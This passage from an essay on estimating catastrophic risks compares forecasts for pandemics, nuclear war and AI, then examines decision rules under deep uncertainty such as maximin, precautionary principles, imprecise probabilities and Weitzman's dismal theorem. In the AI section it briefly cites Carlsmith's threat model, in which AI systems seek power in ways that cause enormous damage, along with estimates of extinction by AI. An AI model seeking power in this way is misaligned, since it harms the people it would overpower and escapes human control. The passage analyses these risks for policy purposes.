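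There are very few past events from which to estimate the risk of engineered pandemics. Japan used biological weapons against China during the Second World War, but for most of the tournament's questions about such weapons, forecasters found no past event that qualified. They had to judge how hard it would be to make a pathogen that was both lethal and contagious enough, and whether anyone would want to release it. Many doubted that a state would choose a weapon whose spread it could not control, but others pointed out that this might not deter someone who wanted to kill everyone. Estimates of how often pathogens escape from laboratories add some evidence, but forecasters disagreed about whether to count suspected escapes or only confirmed ones.

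The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far short of the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, so most forecasters started from a rate of zero for nuclear catastrophes. Some used the *rule of three*. If an event has not happened in n years, one can be about 95% confident that its annual probability is below 3/n. Seventy-seven years without a nuclear catastrophe give a ceiling of about 3.9% a year. At that annual risk, a catastrophe by 2100 would be about 95% likely, so the record alone rules out very little.

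Forecasters therefore turned to near misses, such as false alarms and the Cuban missile crisis, and estimated how likely each was to have led to war. Suppose there were ten such incidents in 77 years and each had a 1% chance of starting a war. The annual risk would be about 0.13%, and the risk by 2100 nearly 10%. If the chance per incident were 0.1%, the risk by 2100 would be only about 1%. Nobody can observe that chance, and governments may have kept some incidents secret. Forecasters also have to estimate how many people a war would kill, and that estimate depends partly on disputed models of nuclear winter.

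*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports a separate survey in which 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median was 5% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The tournament's superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people, by 2050. Any event that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the lower death toll should have received the higher probability. The five extra years are unlikely to explain the difference. The two surveys had different participants, so individuals may not have been inconsistent, but the comparison suggests that superforecasters' answers on nuclear war can easily vary by a factor of two or more.

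For AI there is no relevant record at all. Someone could extrapolate from deaths that AI has already caused, but titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, objects that the result would describe current systems, while people are worried about future ones. Forecasters have to rely on arguments. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke his into steps. He gave a 65% chance that by 2070 people would be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan and act strategically, and an 80% chance that there would then be strong incentives to do so. He put a 40% chance on such systems being much harder to build safely than to build in a form that seeks power but still looks attractive to use. Finally, he gave a 65% chance that some of them would then seek power in ways that did enormous damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth. Multiplied together,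 these come to

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%

and further steps brought his figure for an existential catastrophe down to 5%. He later raised it to more than 10%.

Breaking the problem into steps lets a critic see which one she disagrees with, but the probability given to each step is still a judgement. Lowering each of the four probabilities by ten percentage points would bring the product down to about 6%, and raising each by ten points would bring it up to about 25%. Other people's estimates vary much more. James Fodor put the chance of extinction by AI before 2120 at 0.0005%, which is 20,000 times smaller than Ord's figure for an existential catastrophe over the same period. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* (2026) quotes the computing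 professor Hussein Abbass, who calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific".

Ord asked readers of *The Precipice* not to take his numbers as precise, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude. His views have changed since 2020. Broad and Metz (2026) report in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* that he now thinks the nuclear risk has risen, while for pandemics and AI he sees many changes but no clear overall direction.

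### Forecasters underestimated AI progress

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checks 38 of the 172 questions. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%. Across this question and three others about AI performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

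This is too little evidence to vindicate the people who gave high probabilities of extinction, because experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in two climate technologies, where both groups were too optimistic. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So the experts may have expected faster technological progress in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants in both groups were no more accurate than a simple formula that assumed nothing would change.

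The institute also found essentially no link between how accurately people answered the resolved short-range questions and how worried they were about extinction.

A forecast of extinction by AI depends on how soon very capable systems arrive and on what happens after that. The Olympiad result is evidence only about the timing. Superforecasters who answered a survey at the end of the tournament put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 0.225%. Asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, they raised this to 1%. For AI specialists, the same assumption raised the figure from 2% to 6%. Even when both groups assumed early arrival, the specialists' figure was still six times the superforecasters', so most of the disagreement must have been about what such systems would do and whether people could control them.

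The surprise gives superforecasters a reason to raise their estimate towards their own 1%. It may justify an estimate above 1%, because AI that arrives long before 2070 would leave less time to make it safe. The survey question did not distinguish such an early arrival from one closer to 2070.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against using such figures. They argue that governments owe people an explanation when they restrict their freedom, and that a number counts as an explanation only if the forecaster can justify it. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

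An insurer justifies its estimate of the probability of a car accident by counting accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how often large ones occur. No comparable theory exists for AI, so a forecaster has to rely on her own judgement, which people might trust if she had been right before.

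Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record would not show that his estimates of rare catastrophes can be trusted. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that he never goes below 1%. He therefore overestimates a one-in-a-million disaster by a factor of 10,000, and rarer ones by more. But it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of detecting the difference with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another. The first rule may even give him a reason to do this, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already fear extinction are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

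The tournament's results mostly support this. Months of debate failed to bring the participants to agreement, and their accuracy on other questions did not show whom to believe. The policy that Narayanan and Kapoor draw from it is harder to accept. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, because they think restrictions would probably increase the danger. They prefer measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their essay replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and governments should also want measures that would help if the risk were high.

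Their answer is that whoever proposes to limit people's freedom must justify the estimate behind the proposal. The strong precautionary principle instead puts the burden of proof on those who oppose the limits. When the evidence is this poor, whichever side bears the burden loses, so the choice between these two rules decides the policy. The unreliability of the estimates is no reason to prefer either rule.

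Expected-value reasoners can answer, as Phillips-Robins did, that a government which does nothing is also making a bet. Suppose a restriction would halve the chance of extinction by AI, and its cost is equivalent to one-thousandth of the loss from extinction. It is worth having if

p × 0.5 > 0.001, or p > 0.2%

where p is the chance of extinction without the restriction. A government that turns it down is acting as if p were below 0.2%. It does not need to know p exactly, only which side of the line it is on. Both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the specialists' 3% are above the line, so for this decision their disagreement would not matter. Fodor's estimate is far below it.

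I think this reply is right about the consequences of refusing, but it does not make any of the estimates better founded. Narayanan and Kapoor could also say that a government may refuse for lack of justification without believing anything about p. (The stronger claim, that a rational person must have a probability for everything, relies on the Dutch book argument about bettors who can be made to lose for certain, which the next section examines.) The calculation also requires an estimate of how much the restriction would reduce the danger. The tournament's participants were asked only for an overall probability, and their answers already included their guesses about what governments would do. The separate nuclear survey was more useful here because its participants judged that six measures, including a crisis communications network, would together halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

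### From measurable risk to Knightian uncertainty

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and at most four do. Her *belief* that a roll will show a star, in Lohn's technical sense, is therefore 1/6, and its *plausibility* is 4/6. If she guesses that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, she will give a probability of 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures her ignorance, and it would close if she saw the other three sides.

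Lohn shows that two groups could put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.1% and 25% and still see equally strong evidence for it. They would differ only over how much evidence there is against it and how much is unknown. He recommends that policymakers ask experts separately about the evidence for, the evidence against and the unknowns. This would be an improvement, although he accepts that the answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable. A plausibility threshold based on his measure would be awkward, because someone who knows nothing about a danger would have to call it fully plausible.

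By this standard, natural pandemics come closest to measurable risk. People have observed many of the possible outcomes, at least for outbreaks that kill around 1% of humanity, and estimates of the annual rate differ by a factor of about five. Nuclear war comes next. Its causes and weapons are familiar, and specialists and superforecasters differed by only a factor of two on the chance of a catastrophe. But the crucial probabilities come from judgements about wars that did not happen. Engineered pandemics are nearer to Knightian uncertainty, because biologists understand a lot about pathogens but there is no useful record of people trying to cause a global pandemic.

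AI is the hardest of these risks to measure. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that it goes beyond Knightian uncertainty, because analysts cannot even list the events whose probabilities they would need to estimate. That is true of the many ways AI could do harm, though extinction is an outcome anyone can name. They propose that one group keep inventing detailed disaster scenarios while insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the likelihood and cost of each. This could reveal dangers that nobody had considered, but the underwriters would have no past claims on which to base their estimates.

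## Should we avoid the worst case when probabilities are unknown?

A decision-maker who cannot put a defensible probability on a disaster can still judge how bad it would be. The maximin rule relies on that judgement alone, selecting the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, explains the rule with an example from Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Being shot is worse than a slap, so the maximin choice is B. A might be better if it were almost certain to pay the $100, but Sunstein stipulates that nobody can say how likely any of the outcomes is.

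Most people would choose B too, partly because B's best outcome is only $50 worse than A's. If A's best outcome were $10 million, many people would find the choice harder, but B would still be the maximin choice.

### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, defends maximin for one special decision. He imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society before they know what place they will have in it. He thinks maximin suits this choice because it has three features:

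1. The people choosing have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept.

Rawls considered maximin a rule of thumb, best suited to cases with all three features to a high degree. He also describes a series of choices in which following it eventually becomes irrational. One option gives either 0 or n, and the other gives either 1/n or 1. Maximin always takes the second option, because 1/n is more than 0. That may be sensible when n is 2, but when n is a million, it means giving up a chance at a million to guarantee at least a millionth. Rawls replies that such choices can't arise in the design of a just society, where other principles limit how far people's prospects can diverge. A regulator deciding about a new technology can't give this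 reply, because nothing similar limits how much good a technology might do.

Gardiner's core precautionary principle applies Rawls's reasoning to public policy. When all three conditions hold, a government should act to avoid the worst case. Gardiner adds a plausibility threshold, so that only realistic threats count. He argued that climate change met the conditions because the complexity of the climate made probabilities unreliable, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees about the cost. He expects that a government doing everything it could to avoid the worst case would raise energy prices and cause unemployment and poverty, which people care a great deal about. Disputes over real cases will often be about how much people care about what a precaution would sacrifice, since most precautions sacrifice something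 that matters to somebody.

*There is no core to precaution* argues that Gardiner's principle doesn't match people's intuitions even in his own leading cases, and that no single decision rule could capture precaution. Perhaps no single rule can capture everything people call precaution, but a government still needs some way to choose when it doesn't know the probabilities.

### A job in Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin soon after Rawls's book appeared. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi 1975) imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of that choice is death, so under maximin she must stay in New York, however safe the plane and however good the job. By the same reasoning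 she could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi thinks the basic mistake is to let a possibility control a decision no matter how improbable it is.

This is a good argument against using maximin for everything, but the case doesn't meet Rawls's conditions, because the traveller can look up how often planes crash and cares a lot about the better job. Harsanyi's further claim, that maximin gives sensible advice only where its expected utility is at or near the maximum, is more of a challenge to Gardiner.

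Suppose that refusing a technology is worth 0, and permitting it brings either a gain g or a loss L. An expected-value reasoner refuses if the probability of the loss is greater than

g / (g + L)

If the loss is 99,999 times the gain, expected value favors refusing the gamble when the probability of disaster is above 1 in 100,000. Rawls's conditions describe a case like this, with a small gain and a terrible loss, so anyone who thinks the disaster even slightly likely will refuse under either expected value or maximin. If the gain is half as large as the loss, the two rules agree only when the probability is above one in three. Maximin is much harder to defend in that case, but Gardiner doesn't recommend it there because the gain is no longer small.

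So Harsanyi seems right that maximin and expected value mostly agree in the cases where maximin is attractive. Gardiner's principle may still be useful in those cases, because a government can follow it without agreeing on a probability.

Other economists objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks this objection doesn't apply, because risk aversion describes how a person chooses between risks with known probabilities, and maximin's defenders are talking about cases in which nobody knows the probabilities.

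### Sunstein's change of emphasis

Sunstein himself has become more sympathetic to maximin. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it would probably reduce people's well-being. He allowed that it could be attractive in four situations:

1. The worst case is very bad and fairly likely.
2. It is very unlikely, but so bad that preventing it is still worth the cost in expected value.
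3. The probabilities have a fat tail.
4. Regulators face Knightian uncertainty.

In the first two situations, ordinary cost–benefit analysis may already justify preventing the worst case, as Sunstein says. Fat tails also affect expected value. Knightian uncertainty is the only situation in which maximin can guide a choice that expected value can't.

Sunstein's 2021 book, *Averting Catastrophe*, put more weight on that last situation. According to the publisher's description, he argues that maximin "may be necessary" when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate. By 2024 he thought it reasonable to take strong protective measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, while accepting that some of these measures might turn out to be excessive.

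But Sunstein warns that removing the worst case may impose high costs and create new risks. For example, a government that wanted to remove every worst case from a pandemic might have to keep people at home indefinitely. Sunstein also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, alongside other very bad dangers with probabilities of up to 90%. If it follows maximin, it spends its money on the possible catastrophes first and may have nothing left for a disaster that is very likely to happen.

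His second warning is that precautions may prevent "miracles", enormous benefits whose probability is also low or unknown. In *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, Rowell (2020) calls such benefits "wonders" and treats them as the counterpart of catastrophes. If officials can't estimate the chance of either, it is not obvious why they should consider only the catastrophe. Under *maximax*, the optimistic opposite of maximin, they would choose the option with the best possible outcome. The usual answer is that a catastrophe may be irreversible, while people can often pursue a missed benefit later. That is a reason for caution about irreversible catastrophes, but it doesn't apply when the missed benefit would have prevented one.

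The third warning is that a precaution may create new risks of unknown probability. In that case maximin has to compare the worst cases on both sides, and may end up opposing the precaution. (This is related to Sunstein's older objection that precautionary rules can paralyse a government.)

Sunstein also worries that Gardiner's principle is trivial when its conditions fully hold. People hardly need a theory to justify spending $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. For less obvious cases, he suggests a rough cost–benefit analysis without probabilities, in which officials ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose allowing a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would ban it, but a country that can easily bear a $10 million loss has little reason to give up the chance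 of $2 billion. If the possible loss were a large number of deaths, the ban would look much better. Maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes, but this comparison also requires officials to say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

### When a range is enough

Regulators usually know something about a probability. Sunstein thinks that most regulatory problems involve at worst *bounded uncertainty*, where experts can give a range, such as 1% to 5%, but can't say which figures within it are more likely. For these cases he recommends *break-even analysis*, which means working out how large a benefit or probability would have to be to justify a decision, then checking whether the whole range falls above or below that threshold.

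In one of his examples, a cybersecurity rule would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, so the government should adopt the rule. In another, a new technology would impose costs of $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, so a ban would be a mistake. If the cybersecurity rule cost $1 billion instead, the cost would fall within the range of possible benefits, and officials would have to judge whether the benefits were likely to exceed it.

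Break-even analysis helps less under pure Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein describes a technology with benefits of $900 million and a wide range of very serious harms to which no one can assign probabilities. If we assume the worst of those harms would be $900 billion, the break-even probability is 1 in 1,000. An analyst can calculate this figure, but in this case nobody knows whether the true probability is above or below it.

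People with no evidence favouring one possibility over another can still assign probabilities by using the *principle of insufficient reason*, which treats all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein considers this arbitrary, and the result also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If they list only "disaster" and "no disaster", the chance of disaster is 50%. If they list "extinction", "a lesser disaster" and "no disaster", the chance of some disaster rises to about 67%, even though they have no new evidence.

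### Are probabilities ever missing?

Like Friedman, many economists reply that people act as if they had a probability for everything, so probabilities are never missing. Friedman took this view from the statistician L. J. Savage. Phillips-Robins gives the example of New Yorkers who might say it is impossible to assign a probability to a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow. They still take the subway to work, which they surely wouldn't do if they thought an attack at all likely.

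The *Dutch book argument* is meant to show that a rational person must have precise probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose one ticket pays £1 if a disaster happens this century and another pays £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one will pay. If someone considers 30p a fair price for the first ticket and 80p for the second, a bookmaker can sell her both for £1.10, and she is certain to lose 10p. If her prices add up to only 90p, the bookmaker can buy both tickets from her, and she loses 10p when she pays out the £1. She is safe only if her prices add up to £1, just as the probabilities of the two outcomes must add up to 1.

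The argument assumes that she has one price for each ticket, whether she is buying or selling. But she might pay no more than 10p for the disaster ticket and sell it for no less than 30p, and for the other ticket her limits might be 70p and 90p. Buying both would cost her at most 80p and selling both would bring in at least £1.20, so the bookmaker can't make a certain profit from her. Her limits fit a range of probabilities for the disaster, from 10% to 30%. The Dutch book argument therefore rules out inconsistent probabilities, but a person can avoid a certain loss without choosing a single probability.

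Phillips-Robins accepts that many commentators find it far-fetched to require people to take one side of every bet. He replies that people can decline a bet but can't avoid making a decision, because doing nothing is also a decision.

That is true, but it doesn't show that a policymaker who does nothing has a precise probability in mind. At most, we can infer from a policymaker's choice that they think the probability is above or below some threshold, such as the 0.2% chance of extinction above which the restriction in the earlier example was worth having. Even that inference assumes that the policymaker maximises expected value. An official who bans a technology because of maximin would have banned it at any probability of disaster, so we can't tell from the ban how likely she thinks the disaster is.

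Sunstein defends Knight and Keynes by arguing that people's choices can imply probabilities that they don't know. An observer could infer probabilities from how his two Labradors respond to traffic and strangers, but this doesn't show that the dogs know the risks. He also describes an urn of 250 blue and green balls in an unknown proportion. A player wins $1,000 for drawing a blue ball and pays $1,000 for drawing a green one. Someone may agree to play, but her decision isn't evidence of how many balls are blue. The political theorist Jon Elster makes a similar point about the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. A political scientist could give a figure if pressed, but nobody would want to act on it.

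The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule conclude that in such cases maximin and maximax are equally rational, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Phillips-Robins objects that officials should improve bad estimates by studying the problem systematically and correcting for known biases, which also affect intuitions about precaution. This is good advice when more study would help, but it doesn't cover what to do in the meantime if experts have studied the problem and still disagree by a factor of thousands.

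I think Friedman is right that people can't avoid acting, and that Knight and Keynes are also right that the evidence sometimes doesn't support any particular probability. An official may have only a best guess, but if the evidence is consistent with any probability between 1% and 30%, she should at least check whether a different guess in that range would change her decision.

### Four rules and four different choices

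Some decision theorists represent this kind of partial knowledge with *imprecise probabilities*, a set or range of probabilities instead of a single one. Choosing is difficult when different probabilities within the range favour different options.

In the following hypothetical, a regulator thinks a technology has a 10% to 30% chance of being dangerous and can't narrow the range. She can permit the technology, ban it, or issue one of two licences that reduce both the possible gain and the possible loss.

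| Option | Value if dangerous | Value if safe | Expected value at 20% | Lowest expected value, 10% to 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | −200 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 200 |
| Light licence | −100 | 70 | 36 | 19 | 100 |
| Strict licence | −50 | 40 | 22 | 13 | 60 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If she takes the middle of the range and maximises expected value, she permits the technology. If she uses maximin, she bans it.

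*Γ-maximin* (gamma-maximin) lies between these two. The regulator finds each option's lowest expected value across the range of probabilities, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. Here the lowest values occur when the probability is 30%, so she issues the light licence.

*Minimax regret* selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result that any option would have achieved in the same circumstances. If the technology is dangerous, a strict licence has a regret of 50, because a ban would have avoided the loss. If the technology is safe, the regret is 60, because permission would have brought 100 instead of 40. The strict licence's largest regret is therefore 60, while every other option could have a regret of at least 100, so the rule selects the strict licence.

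An expected-value reasoner can rule out the strict licence and the ban, because neither has the highest expected value at any probability within the range. Within that range, permission has the highest expected value if the chance of danger is below about 23%, and the light licence has the highest above that. Minimax regret can still pick the strict licence because, in its usual form, it takes no account of probabilities.

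Minimax regret can also change which option a regulator should choose when options she would not have chosen are removed. Suppose she learns that she has no legal power to permit the technology or issue the light licence. The largest regret from a ban falls to 40, since the most she could now miss is the strict licence's gain, while the largest regret from the strict licence is still 50. Under minimax regret, she should now switch from the strict licence to the ban. Most theories of rational choice forbid this. *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring 2009) argues that someone facing unclear probabilities should look for a robust choice, roughly one that does tolerably well whichever probability is correct, and that what counts as robust legitimately depends on the alternatives.

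Another approach is to be cautious about bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) calls this attitude risk-avoidance and concludes that it is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than pessimism about unclear probabilities. In one simple version, the regulator squares the probability of the better outcome. With a 20% chance of danger, the 80% chance of safety then counts as 64%, and the value of permission falls from 40 to −8. A regulator who reasons this way needs probabilities, but can be precautionary without settling whether Knightian uncertainty exists.

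### When no option removes the worst case

Maximin settled the choice in the example because the options had different worst outcomes. Phillips-Robins points out that for a policymaker worried about a pandemic, every policy leaves some chance of the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them all equally and gives her no basis for deciding how much to spend or on what.

She could instead choose the policy that makes the worst outcome least likely. She may not need numbers for this, since she can know that one laboratory is safer than another without knowing the chance of an accident in either. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, studies rules of this kind. He represents the decision-maker's uncertainty with a set of probability assignments, and counts one event as at least as likely as another only if its probability is at least as high in every assignment. As a result,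 many pairs of events can't be compared.

Extending a theorem by Martin Peterson, Stewart proves that one such rule contradicts a very modest principle of choice. The rule prohibits an option if it is more likely than an alternative to cause a catastrophe, but allows either option if both are equally likely to cause one. The principle is that, other things being equal, an option is better if it makes a bad outcome less likely. Suppose two policies carry the same risk of extinction, but one is less likely to cause a recession. The principle requires choosing that policy, while the rule allows either.

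Stewart recognises that defenders of precaution can escape this result by letting ordinary costs and benefits break ties, as the lexical rule discussed earlier does. His second theorem covers a version that says nothing about ties, but it relies on an Archimedean condition, which is related to the continuity requirement that Harsanyi used against maximin. Someone who believes that no benefit can justify a higher risk of catastrophe already rejects conditions like that. Still, the theorems show that she can't avoid the conflict just by saying that the probabilities are unclear.

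### Does a plausibility threshold need probabilities?

Gardiner's principle needs a plausibility threshold to rule out invented disasters. But if officials know nothing about the probability of a threat, it is hard to see how they can dismiss it as unrealistic. Phillips-Robins argues that the threshold reintroduces probabilities, and that it should differ between dangers. A 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant might be acceptable when a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. Once officials have figures this precise, he says, they might as well use them for cost–benefit analysis. Sunstein also finds the threshold puzzling, but suggests that Gardiner may have in mind cases where people know that a probability is trivial.

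Using a threshold requires some knowledge of probabilities, but less than calculating an expected value does. To dismiss a threat, an official only has to be confident that its probability is below the threshold. She may be confident that one disaster has a less than one in a billion chance of happening, but unable to say whether the chance of another is closer to 1% or 20%. Gardiner can therefore use a threshold and still hold that we lack reliable probabilities for the threats above it.

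It is harder to say where the line should be. Using the same line for every danger ignores the difference between a local accident and the end of civilisation. If the line depends on what is at stake, an obvious place for it is g / (g + L), the break-even probability from expected-value reasoning. This is 0.1% for a loss 999 times the gain, and 0.001% for a loss 99,999 times the gain. A precautionary rule that uses this line differs from expected value only when the range of available probabilities falls on both sides of it. In that case, someone following the rule would refuse because of the doubt, while an expected-value reasoner would decide using a best guess.

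Another possibility is to measure plausibility separately from probability. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, note that decision theory usually either includes a possible state of the world or excludes it, and offers no guidance on which states to include. Telling people to include the "credible" ones doesn't help much, since the Oxford English Dictionary, as Manski had earlier found, defines *credible* as "believable" and *believable* as "credible". He and Dominitz propose giving each state a score from 0 to 1 for the degree to which it should be included. Unlike probabilities, the scores need not add up to 1, so a decision-maker can take one threat more seriously without taking the others less seriously.

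They then use the scores as weights in three standard rules. Expected value and minimax regret still give sensible results, but maximin often does not. Maximin compares options only by their lowest weighted value. When all the outcomes have positive values, for example, a higher score for a state raises its weighted values, which makes them less likely to be the lowest. A threat can therefore lose its influence on the decision as it becomes more plausible.

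## Does expected-value reasoning break down at extreme stakes?

Expected value can give strange answers at extreme stakes even when every outcome has a probability. The expected value may be infinite, or it may depend almost entirely on one very unlikely outcome. The probabilities may also be wrong, because they come from arguments, and an argument can be more likely to contain a mistake than the disaster is to happen.

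### How an ordinary calculation becomes infinite

An expected loss can be infinite even without Taleb and colleagues' assumption that extinction is infinitely bad. Weitzman (2009) showed this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, using the standard economic assumption of *constant relative risk aversion*. Under this assumption, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to someone whose consumption is C, where η (eta) measures risk aversion. If η is 2, a person whose consumption halves values an extra unit four times as much as before. If her consumption falls to 1% of its old level, she values it 10,000 times as much.

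Set today's consumption at 1, and let Y be the natural logarithm of consumption in about two centuries. Zero means no change, and each step of one below zero divides consumption by about 2.7. What people would give up today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future depends on the expected value of e^(−ηY). If Y has a normal distribution and we know its mean μ and standard deviation s, that expected value is

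exp(−ημ + η²s²/2)

which is finite.

But people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, so they have to average over all the values it might have, including large ones. The forecast then changes from a normal distribution to a Student's t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fat tails. Far below zero, the probability shrinks only in proportion to 1/|Y|^m, where m is larger when people have more data or prior knowledge. The contribution of a distant outcome to the sum is roughly proportional to

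e^(η|Y|) / |Y|^m

and the top of this fraction eventually grows faster than the bottom, whatever the value of m. If η is 2 and m is 10, the fraction is about 0.002 at Y = −5, 0.05 at Y = −10 and 23,000 at Y = −20. Adding up all the outcomes gives infinity. More data would thin the tail, but no finite amount would thin it enough, because extreme disasters are what the data contains least of.

At Y = −20, people would be living on about a 500-millionth of today's consumption, so they would have starved long before. Weitzman therefore puts a floor under consumption, a level at which civilisation ends. He ties it to a number λ (lambda), which measures how much people would sacrifice to avoid a small risk of reaching it. If λ is 1,000, they would give up about 0.1% of their consumption to remove a one-in-a-million risk. When η is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption, and the share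 people would give up to remove a probability p of falling to it is

pλ / (1 + pλ)

The table shows how much this share depends on the floor. The 83% is Weitzman's own example, and the other figures follow from the formula.

| λ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Worth giving up to remove a 1-in-200 risk | Worth giving up to remove a 1-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 0.01% |
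| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 1% |

Every figure is now finite, and a smaller probability again means a smaller sacrifice. But nobody can observe λ for a whole civilisation. Under Weitzman's *dismal theorem*, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ does, however much data people have.

Weitzman calls this a "generalized precautionary principle" for dangers with no known upper limit. Analysts often leave out catastrophes whose probabilities are small and poorly known. He thinks poor knowledge makes these catastrophes more important, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who calculates without them. His figures for climate change were, by his own account, extremely crude. He assumed a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He worried much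 less about asteroids, because astronomers know something about their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, argues in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that Weitzman's utility function has absurd consequences if it has no floor. It implies that people should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of its hitting the Earth were 1 in 10 to the power of a million. In fact, societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

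Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail is not enough to make the sum infinite. In his simplified version, whether the sum is infinite depends on both how fat the tail is and how risk-averse people are. To estimate the tail, he looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Disasters were common, with output falling at least 15% from its peak in 11% of the ten-year periods. But he estimated that the tail was thin enough for the sum to be infinite only if risk aversion were about 4 or more, twice the value Weitzman uses.

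This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but less so about the end of civilisation. The countries in the sample could trade with and receive aid from other countries, while after a global collapse there would be nobody to help. The theorem depends on the part of the tail beyond the worst national disaster, and the data can't show whether the tail gets fatter there.

The two economists also disagreed about the climate figures. Weitzman had averaged the upper extremes of 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Nordhaus objected that if the studies are partly independent, combining their evidence should give a narrower range. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answered that most of the studies used different models, so analysts could not treat them as repeated measurements of the same thing. He added that even if the correction cut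 the probability of extreme warming from 5% to 2%, he would still find the risk disturbing. Nordhaus also suggested using ice-core data to cap the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 12°C, which would make the sum finite. Weitzman argued that such caps leave the damage at high temperatures almost as uncertain as before.

Models of that damage usually start from what economists believe about two or three degrees of warming. Suppose T degrees of warming leaves people with a fraction 1/(1 + 0.01T²) of their consumption. At 2°C they lose 3.8%. The formula e^(−0.01T²) gives a loss of 3.9%, so evidence from mild warming could hardly distinguish the two. But at 20°C the first formula leaves people with 20% of their consumption and the second with less than 2%. Weitzman complained that economists preferred the first kind of formula mainly because they were used to it. He also noted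 that Nordhaus's own climate models assumed constant relative risk aversion, so if that assumption was unreliable at the extremes, Nordhaus's results were in doubt too.

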